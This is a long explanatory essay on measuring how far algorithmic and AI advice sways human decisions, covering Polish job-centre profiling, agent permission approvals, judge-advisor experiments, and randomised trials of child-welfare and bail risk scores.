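From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get very little. The software scored 24 items. Eight came from existing records, and a client counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept or change the profile.

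Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites government figures showing that counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. The counsellors knew they could override the software, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

The software made changing a profile harder than accepting one. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and a green message warned that the system registered all changes. The ministry could check them later. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the override rate at just under one in 100. It adds that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

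The counsellors had a good deal of influence that the log didn't record as theirs, because they chose what to enter, even though an agreement rate above 99% suggests that the computer made nearly all the decisions. The ministry advised them to hide the list of possible answers from the interviewee. They asked open questions and then picked the option that seemed closest. A question about obstacles to finding work, for example, had 22 possible answers, and homelessness was not among them. One counsellor told the researchers that she entered "too much competition" if a homeless applicant's main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if it was personal hygiene.

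Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score would have been. If a counsellor does this by choosing the answers, the log shows a human accepting the computer's classification, even though the counsellor had chosen the profile beforehand. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many counsellors treated the computer as the final authority, others used the score as one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

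The time stamps are more informative here than the override rate. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Some questions were hard enough that counsellors had to explain them, so Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors sometimes filled in answers without asking. An auditor could check this by recording a sample of interviews and comparing what people said with what the counsellor entered.

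It would be difficult to work out how many profiles the software changed, even with perfect records of the interviews. Before 2014, Polish law gave priority to groups such as the long-term unemployed, and nobody sorted people into these three profiles. The old files therefore have no profiles that counsellors assigned without the software. For a comparison, the government would have had to ask some counsellors to assign profiles without seeing the score.

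Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because Parliament had let the government decide which data the tool could use, instead of specifying this in law. The court's reason was unrelated to overrides. The government then abolished the profiling.

### Reasons only for rejections

The UK Home Office has used a tool with a similar imbalance, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends cases and actions to immigration officials. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, reported in 2024 that officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office says a human remains responsible for each decision.

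If the tool is usually right, a rejection is more likely to be a mistake, so it makes sense to require officials to explain rejections in writing. The explanations can also help developers find faults in the tool. But the requirement can also discourage officials from rejecting recommendations. Suppose an official disagrees with 10 recommendations in 100, three of them strongly. If each rejection takes ten minutes of writing, she may reject only those three. The log then shows 97% agreement, although she agreed with only 90%. Both the recommendation and the form influenced the other seven decisions.

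The rule also means that officials explain only their rejections, which already show that they did not simply follow the recommendation. Reasons for accepting a recommendation would be more useful to a later reviewer, because they might help show whether the official had any reasons of her own. Requiring a sentence in every case would remove the penalty for disagreeing, but busy officials would soon paste in a stock sentence. Requiring a fuller explanation in a random sample of cases, including both acceptances and rejections, would probably produce better evidence for the same amount of work.

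### Approving an AI agent's actions

Agreement rates are also available for AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a programmer and often ask permission before they act. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. The percentage alone doesn't show whether people are approving without reading or whether most requests are harmless steps in a task they asked for.

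The approval rate also depends on which actions require permission. In October 2025 Anthropic said that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a part of the computer where it can do little damage, had cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Suppose a user approves 93 requests out of 100, and a sandbox then removes 84 that she would have approved. She now approves 9 out of 16, or 56%. She decides the remaining requests the same way as before, so the lower rate doesn't mean she has become more cautious.

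Many users stop approving individual actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. An auditor who counted only approvals would miss this kind of supervision. Counting interruptions would capture part of it, but when a user lets the agent continue, the auditor can't tell from the log whether she was watching.

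## Experiments that record a judgement before and after AI advice

The records of insurance denials and unemployment profiles show what people did with a computer's result but not what they thought before seeing it. Psychologists who study advice record that earlier judgement with the judge-advisor design, in which a person (the "judge") answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The adviser may be another person or an algorithm.

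The first answer is a baseline judgement. If Ames and Burke, the two benefits officers with identical log lines, had each recorded one, Ames's line would read "refuse, AI recommends refusal, refuse" and Burke's "approve, AI recommends refusal, refuse". A reviewer could then see that only Burke switched to refusal after the AI's advice.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate a weight of advice:

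weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an officer estimates a 40% risk that a claim is fraudulent. The AI's estimate is 60%, and after seeing it she changes hers to 55%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. An office might therefore increase its software's influence just by telling staff that the software gives good advice.

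The weight doesn't show whether the advice changed the outcome. If the office investigates every claim with a risk above 50%, the officer who moved from 40% to 55% opened an investigation because of the AI. But so did an officer who moved from 49% to 51% after seeing the AI's estimate of 69%, and her weight is only 0.1. An officer who moved from 70% to the AI's 90% has a weight of 1 but would have investigated without the advice.

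An average weight can also hide differences between officers. If ten officers average 0.3, all ten may have moved 30% of the way to the AI's figure, or three may have adopted it while seven ignored it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning about this. An auditor would need each officer's figures to tell these cases apart.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because it then divides by zero. It also gives odd results when the two are close. An officer who starts at 59%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 62% has a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which describes a forecasting experiment, therefore leaves out rounds in which the advice and first answer were less than five units apart, and limits every weight to between 0 and 1. The average weight was then 0.41 for a personal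 AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they remove information. Cutting negative weights to 0 makes an officer who reacted against the advice look like one who ignored it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses a version of the formula that drops minus signs, which is worse for this purpose. If the officer had lowered her estimate from 40% to 30% after seeing the AI's 60%, this version would give a weight of 0.5, the same as if she had raised it to 50%. A court that hears an average weight from an expert should ask which formula the expert used and which cases the expert left out.

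### Switching on yes-or-no decisions

For a choice such as approve or refuse, researchers can count how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of decisions a person changed to agree with the system, divided by the number on which the two initially disagreed.

The switch fraction can distinguish between offices that have the same agreement rate. In the two imaginary offices that each followed the AI in 970 of 1,000 cases, it would be 40% in the first (20 switches out of 50 disagreements) and 92.5% in the second (370 out of 400). An auditor should also report switches as a share of all decisions, because the first office's 20 switches are only 2% of its cases.

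The switch fraction leaves out every case where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Agreement can still raise the person's confidence, as it may have done for Ames. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the AI's prediction. An office that recorded the same ratings could detect a rise in confidence.

Confidence ratings also help to interpret a switch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 answers, from 27 people, that initially differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. If half the people at one level of confidence switched, about 37% would switch at the next level up. The sample is small and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the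 pattern is what one would expect. A hesitant officer might have changed her mind on a second look even without the AI, so the AI is a likelier cause when a confident officer switches straight after seeing the recommendation.

### Helpful and harmful switches

A switch can correct a mistake or introduce one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure the two separately:

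- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person ended with the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person still gave the right answer at the end.

In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Half of them also saw which words had affected the prediction. Without these explanations, people switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and about 28% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, though the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment used reviews selected so that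 the AI was wrong half the time, compared with 14% normally, so it is a poor guide to how often people switch in ordinary use.

Many studies still judge reliance without looking at the first answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took this approach, which they call the traditional view. On this view, people have over-relied on the AI if their final answer matches its wrong advice, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also uses only final decisions. In that experiment, explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Final decisions improved slightly, but readers can't tell from these figures how many of the people who agreed with the AI had changed their minds.

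Schemmer's measures require a right answer for comparison, which is available for hotel reviews. In a benefits office, nobody may know which claims staff should have refused until somebody appeals, and perhaps not even then. A court that only wants to know whether the AI changed a decision can compare the first and final answers without knowing the right one.

### How often people follow the AI and how well they choose

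Two people can follow an AI equally often and get very different results, because one follows it in the right cases. Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

Suppose two officers, Ellis and Frost, each disagree with an AI about 100 claims, half of them routine and half unusual. When they disagree, the AI is right 80% of the time on routine claims, and the officer is right 80% of the time on unusual ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on every routine claim and keep the officer's judgement on every unusual one.

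| | Routine files on which the AI was followed | Unusual files on which the AI was followed | Right answers out of 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best policy | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ellis | 40 | 10 | 68 |
| Frost | 50 | 20 | 68 |

Both officers get 12 fewer right than the best policy would. Ellis follows the AI 50 times, which is the right number, but on some of the wrong files, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Frost follows it 70 times, which is too often, but could not have chosen those 70 files any better, so the loss is reliance loss. The framework divides each loss by the most that good judgement could add, here the 30 answers between 50 and 80, so each officer has a loss of 12/30, or 0.4.

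The two officers need different help. Frost should trust the AI less, while Ellis needs to learn which files it gets wrong. If Ellis's manager told her to be more sceptical of the AI in general, she would probably do worse.

The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted an earlier experiment, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, a US law-school entrance test, with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that people were following the AI too much. People did follow it too much, but this accounted for few of the marks they lost. They lost most of those marks by following it on the wrong questions.

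The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. It does not yet handle an officer who settles on an answer between the two, as the one who chose 55% did. Chatbots are even harder to handle. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer and that people can use parts of it, so researchers may need other measures.

### Doctors who answered twice

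Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 US doctors on written cases based on real patients. They assigned 27 to use a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its reply and submitted final answers.

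Among the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. So the AI seems to have helped about four times as often as it harmed. Scores can miss some of its influence, though, because a doctor can replace one sensible next step with another and get the same score.

Fourteen of these 43 doctors typed nothing to the AI beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its reply. The lack of follow-up questions in a chat log is therefore no evidence that the user ignored the AI's output.

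The AI may not have caused all of the changes. People who answer a question twice sometimes correct themselves, and Everett and colleagues had no group that took a second look without AI. To measure the AI's contribution, they would have needed to subtract the changes such a group made.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by comparing people who received different advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which AI models advised every participant, but the advice varied. About 28 to 40% of the difference between recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. If one model recommended 20 percentage points more in shares than another, its users would end up with roughly 6 to 8 points more. The experiment directly estimates how much the content of the advice mattered, but it doesn't show how the same people would have invested without AI.

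### How asking first changes the result

Asking people for a first answer can affect their final one, because they tend to stick to what they have already said. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes this as one explanation for why people underuse advice. They anchor on their own estimate and give less thought to the adviser's.

The order matters for text as well as numbers. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they appeared first, and often did not change the opinions of people who had already read the reviews themselves. An experiment that asks for an answer before showing the AI's advice may therefore underestimate the AI's influence in an office where staff see its output as soon as they open a file.

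Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice could help protect their independence, but the evidence on whether it improves decisions is mixed. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to following it the right amount, but they were slightly worse at telling when it was right. In Everett's trial, doctors who could use the AI from the start had similar overall scores to those who answered first, but they scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

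The first answer can influence the AI too. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Even so, in a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three initial diagnoses from a doctor working on the same case 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers. An office that wants a second opinion should store the officer's first answer where the AI can't read it.

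People may also behave differently if somebody can see how often they switch to an AI's answer. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to identify blurred images, with the chance of a second, better-paid job. Each worker chose a category, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. The evaluator who helped decide on rehiring saw every worker's final accuracy, but saw how often they had switched for only some of them.

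Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see them switch and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when the evaluator could see, even though they knew that the evaluator had been instructed to judge them only on how accurate they would be with the same AI.

Almog explains this with a simple rule. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects looking dependent on the AI to hurt her as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy, she will switch only when she is less than 80% sure, so she will keep some answers that she knows are less likely to be right than the AI's.

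Her fear would be realistic. When Almog asked rehired workers to rate one another, they penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they earned more by picking accurate partners.

### Why workplace logs rarely contain a first answer

Most of the systems in the earlier cases, including PxDx and Draft One, gave people the computer's output before they had recorded a view of their own. A reviewer of these records may be able to calculate an agreement rate, but not any measure that needs a first answer.

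Logs sometimes record a person's initial judgement by accident. An officer might type, "I'm inclined to approve this claim. Have I missed anything?" That timestamped prompt is good evidence of what she thought before the AI advised her. But it may also have pushed the AI towards approval, as the doctors' answers seem to have influenced the AI in Everett's trial. If the AI agrees with her, a reviewer can't treat its reply as an independent opinion.

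An agency could also vary what officials see, as some field studies do, to estimate influence without asking anyone for a first answer.

### Requiring officials to record a first answer

A regulator or employer could require officials to record a provisional decision before they see the software's. This record would be very valuable to Burke's claimant, though not conclusive, because Burke might have noticed the odd deposit on a second look. But the agency would have to explain what other than the software had changed his mind. Having officials also write a sentence of reasons for their first decision would help a reviewer see whether the AI had changed the grounds for a decision when the result stayed the same.

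A record of an officer's answers before and after AI advice would show less about the AI's long-term influence. After a thousand recommendations, she may have picked up the software's patterns, and her first answer would already reflect them. If the AI also sorts or summarises the files, it has influenced her before she answers. Her first answer is what she decided before seeing one particular output, which may differ from what she would have decided if the office had never used the system.

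The most obvious drawback of recording a judgement before the advice is the extra time it takes. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. At 92 seconds per case, an office with 10,000 cases a year would spend about 256 extra hours. The extra time would be much greater with a tool meant to save officers from reading the whole file, because they would have to read it to give a serious first answer.

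Almog's results suggest a second drawback, which is that some officers will reject good advice in order to look independent if managers use the records to rank staff by how often they switch. An agency could keep the records from line managers and open them only for an audit or a dispute. This would probably reduce the problem but not remove it, because officers would still know that a lawyer might one day ask about every switch.

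The requirement to answer first could also become a formality. A busy officer might enter "refuse" every time and wait for the recommendation. One who worries about her switch rate might enter whatever she expects the AI to recommend, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. All six participants who didn't follow the instructions in Everett's trial were in the group that had to answer first, and some of them gave the AI the case without their own answers. This happened in a one-hour session with a researcher on hand to help, so an office can expect more of it over a year.

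Software can withhold the recommendation until the officer has saved an answer, and can record when she saved it. This prevents her from writing her first answer after seeing the AI's, but she may still enter one without thinking about the case. Almog gave workers a reason to take the first answer seriously by limiting their final choice to that answer or the AI's suggestion. A benefits office could not copy this rule, because an officer who realises that both answers are wrong must be free to give the right one. It could instead check whether first answers vary with the facts of the case, and whether they are about as accurate as decisions that staff make without the software.

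Recording a first answer in only a random sample of cases would take less staff time. If an office did this for 500 of its 10,000 decisions and staff switched to the AI's answer in 60, it could estimate that staff switch in about 12% of all its decisions, provided that they worked in the same way on the rest. That would be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether human review has any effect. Sampling would do little for Burke's claimant unless it included his case. For decisions that can do serious harm before anyone corrects them, such as stopping a family's only income, recording a first answer every time seems worth the extra minute or two per case.

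## Child-welfare and bail scores: varying what officials see

An agency that never recorded its staff's first answers can still estimate how much an AI influenced their decisions if the AI's output varied for reasons unrelated to the cases. Ordinary logs rarely contain such variation. A defendant with a long criminal record tends to get both a high risk score and a high bail, and the judge might have set the same bail after reading the record alone. But if a coin toss decided whether the judge saw the score, the cases in which the judge saw it would be similar on average to the others, and a large difference in bail between the two groups would be due to the score.

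A software fault in Pennsylvania created something close to this by accident. Researchers in Wisconsin and Colorado did it on purpose.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending somebody to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used government records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The tool estimated how likely the authorities were to remove each child from home and how likely someone was to report the child again, and it showed the worker the highest score. If the removal score was 18 or above, the tool also labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

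The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had scored some families as if parts of their records were empty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using data on 11,802 reports. They left out reports the county was legally required to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

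The researchers could not recreate the fault, so the study depended on a record of the scores that workers actually saw. A reviewer who had only rerun the tool on correct inputs would have got the correct scores and wrongly assumed that workers had seen them.

Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. The workers were therefore using something besides the displayed score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could still look up the government records themselves.

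To test whether the displayed score influenced decisions, a reviewer has to hold the correct score fixed and let the displayed one vary. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label. Workers screened in about the same share of these reports whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that workers rarely dropped a serious case because of a low score.

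The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. Workers screened in 66% of all reports with the "mandatory" label, 57% of those that carried it by mistake, and about 45% of reports overall. To work out how many of the mistakenly labeled reports were investigated because of the label, a reviewer would need the screen-in rate for similar reports without it. Below the top range of scores, workers treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with accurate ones. They may have been relying on the inflated scores, or most of the errors may have been too small to matter.

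The tool's arrival seems to have changed decisions. Before August 2016, workers screened in 58% of the reports that the tool would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate hardly changed, so workers were investigating different families. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the displayed score made little difference to serious cases. Workers may have learned from the tool what a high-risk record looks like, and recognised one even when the displayed score was wrong. Something else may also have changed that August, although De-Arteaga and colleagues found no new policy and no shift in the kinds of calls.

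The errors were also concentrated among families with more in their records, so they were not random. This is because a mistaken zero changes the score only if the true figure is not zero. Other mismatches arose because information about a family changed as the case developed, for example when officials identified a different person as the suspected abuser. New information from an investigation could have raised the recalculated score, making the worker who ordered the investigation look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes affected scores less than the fault did. An auditor could remove the doubt by recalculating scores from a copy of the records as they stood on the day of the call.

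### Bail scores in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The county wanted to try the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation.

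From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated a risk assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew the next number, so a prosecutor could not time a charge to ensure that the judge saw the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. They analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and found that providing the scores had little overall effect on those decisions.

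*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the recommendation, even when the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
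| Cash bail where the formula recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where it recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

When shown the score, the judge required cash bail more often in cases where the formula recommended it and less often in cases where it didn't, though the second change is small enough that it could be chance. Because the two changes nearly cancelled out, an auditor who compared only the overall bail rates would have concluded that the score had no influence.

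The 70% in the first row is the rate at which people would have agreed with the computer without seeing its score, a figure missing from the insurance and unemployment logs. Agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher when the score was shown, so the score changed at least about one decision in 18.

Using the complete data, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that decisions shifted modestly but statistically significantly towards the recommendations when the scores were available. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 55% had to pay cash bail when the score was available and 42% when it wasn't. The scores made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed hearings or days in jail before trial. The researchers' best guess is that the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk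 people well, and that bail deterred only about 5% of defendants.

Results elsewhere seem similar. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The prosecution and defence lawyers in Dane County also saw the assessment whenever the judicial officer did. A prosecutor might have asked for cash bail because of a high score, and the officer might have agreed because the prosecutor asked. The trial's estimate correctly includes this influence of the score, since the prosecutor would not have made the request without it. But a lawyer could not use the result to prove that the officer personally relied on the score.

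### Influence without agreement in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a similar trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again, so the teams usually could not look up a score for a comparison-group child on a second report.

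The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. An auditor who looked for influence by checking how well decisions agreed with scores would have found almost none.

Children whose teams could see a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result falls just short of statistical significance, but a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment showed a statistically significant improvement. If the score helped these children without increasing the number of investigations, the most likely explanation is that the teams chose different families to investigate.

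The teams' discussion notes suggest how. When teams could see the score, they wrote more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving more attention for the new allegation. An AI can therefore influence decisions without moving them towards its predictions, and agreement rates don't measure that influence. The researchers found it because they had random assignment, hospital records and the text of the notes.

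For 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, the score happened to be temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. Those children fared about the same as the comparison group, as one would expect if the effect came from seeing the score.

### From an average to one defendant

Trials like these estimate how much a score influences a group of decisions. A defendant in jail wants to know about one.

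Suppose a judge in another court detains 60% of defendants when she sees their scores and 45% when she doesn't, with a coin toss deciding which. She saw a man's score and detained him. The probability of necessity is the chance that she would have released him if the score had been hidden. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that the two percentages cannot fix this chance exactly but do limit it. If *p* is the share she detains with the score shown and *q* the share with it hidden, then:

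- the lowest possible value is (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*, or zero if *q* is larger than *p*
- the highest possible value is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*, divided by *p*

Here the lowest value is (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The highest is 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 92%, because 1 − *q* is 0.55, which is smaller than 0.60.

The range is wide because each defendant in the trial appears under only one condition. The table sorts 100 hypothetical defendants by what the judge would do under each condition, and both columns fit the trial's results exactly.

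| What the judge would do | Score matters least | Score matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Detain with or without the score | 45 | 5 |
| Detain only if she sees the score | 15 | 55 |
| Detain only if she doesn't see it | 0 | 40 |
| Release with or without the score | 40 | 0 |
| **Detained with the score shown** | **60** | **60** |
| **Detained with the score hidden** | **45** | **45** |

In the left-hand column, the score changed her decision for 15 of the 60 people she detained after seeing it. In the right-hand column, it changed her decision for 55 of the 60, but it also led her to release 40 people she would otherwise have detained, so most of its influence cancels out in the totals.

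The answer is exactly 25% only if the score never prevents a detention, leaving the third row empty. That condition is unlikely to hold for a tool that often recommends release, as Dane County's did. It is more plausible if the auditor looks only at cases where the tool recommended detention, though even there a judge might occasionally react against the recommendation and release someone they would otherwise have detained.

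American courts often have to decide whether something more likely than not caused an injury. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether exposure to a hazard more than doubled the risk. Doubling matters because, under the formula, if the judge detained more than twice as many people with the score as without it, the lowest possible probability that the score caused the man's detention would be above 50%. An increase from 45% to 60% is well short of doubling, so the man would fail on these figures alone if he had to prove that the score probably caused his detention. The government would also fail if it had to prove that the judge would probably have detained him anyway, because the probability that the score caused his detention could be as high as 92%.

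The Dane County figures give an even wider range. For defendants with a new-crime score of 5, the 55% and 42% who had to pay cash bail put it at about 24% to 100%. This range treats the two percentages as exact, and sampling error would widen it.

More detail about the cases can narrow the range a great deal. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived tighter limits from recorded characteristics of the people in a study. Suppose half the defendants face serious charges and half face minor ones:

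| | Detained, score shown | Detained, score hidden | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious charges | 90% | 85% | 6–17% |
| Minor charges | 30% | 5% | 83–100% |
| Everyone, ignoring the charge | 60% | 45% | 25–92% |

A man detained on a minor charge now has strong evidence that the score made the difference, while a man detained on a serious charge has almost none, even though the overall percentages haven't changed. An auditor who divides cases this way has to use facts recorded before the score appeared, and should choose the groups before looking at the results. Otherwise, one side in a lawsuit will pick the division that suits it.

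Records of ordinary use, in which officials choose for themselves whether to look at a score, can also help, and *Probabilities of Causation* shows how to combine them with a trial. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses even incomplete knowledge of how the causes fit together to narrow the limits. A court would still hear evidence about the particular case. If the judge said at the hearing that she was inclined to release the man until she read the score, her remark might be better evidence of the score's influence than the statistics.

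### Habits from earlier scores

In Dane County, the judge who saw no printout in one case had seen printouts in many others. She might have learned which records produce a high score and begun to treat defendants with those records more harshly even when she saw no printout. The tool would then have influenced her decisions in the cases with hidden scores too, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

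Raji and Liu (2025) raise a related problem in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half her cases may give it less weight than one who always sees it. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about 30 of every 100 defendants, and the tool recommends detention for all 30. She follows it in 40% of these disagreements if she sees half the scores, and in 60% if she sees them all. The scores would raise her detention rate by 12 percentage points in a trial that hides half of them, but by 18 points in full use.

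The trial could also overestimate the effect of full use. If a judge can act on only so many warnings, doubling the number she sees may make her respond less to each one. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate different ways of distributing scores among judges. Some estimates changed as much as tenfold, and others hardly at all. The simulated judges followed rules that Raji and Liu had chosen, so the results show how large the error could be but not whether it occurred.

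Imai and colleagues had looked for such carry-over by checking whether a judge's decisions depended on how many scores the judge had been given on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of it, but calculated that their test would reliably detect only an effect large enough to nearly triple the odds of a harsher decision. Raji and Liu object that the test shuffles the order of the cases but keeps the overall share with scores at about half, so it can't detect a habit that depends on that share.

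Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose a design in which some officials always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates.

Their design separates two meanings of "without the AI" that a court might confuse. The phrase can mean what an official who has used the tool for years would do if it disappeared today, or what she would do if she had never had it. Hiding the score in one case out of many shows only the first. To test a claim that a tool has made a whole office harsher over the years, the auditor needs the second, which requires officials who have never used the tool.

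### Whether withholding is fair

Dane County used defendants' case numbers to decide whether the judge would see a score at their hearings. A defendant might reasonably object that the court withheld information about him from the judge.

Whether hiding the score harmed a defendant depends on what the score was. Hiding a 5 improved a defendant's chance of avoiding cash bail, while hiding a favourable recommendation may have reduced it. Before the trial, nobody knew whether the tool would improve decisions, and afterwards there was no evidence that it had helped or hurt defendants overall. Hiding information that officials already know to be useful would be harder to defend.

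The Colorado results make the objection more serious. If the estimates are right, hiding the score led to about 34 extra injury admissions for every 1,000 children. The researchers could not have known this in advance, and the county made the tool available for all families after the trial. An agency that kept hiding the score after seeing such a result would need a very good reason.

An agency that hides a score can avoid some of the harm by showing it once the official has entered a provisional decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a trial that deliberately showed wrong scores would be unethical in child protection, which is why an accidental fault was so valuable to them.

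### When there are too few cases

Random withholding needs many similar decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in detentions from 45% to 60%, an auditor needs about 170 cases with the score and 170 without. For a rise from 45% to 50%, the auditor needs about 1,600 of each.

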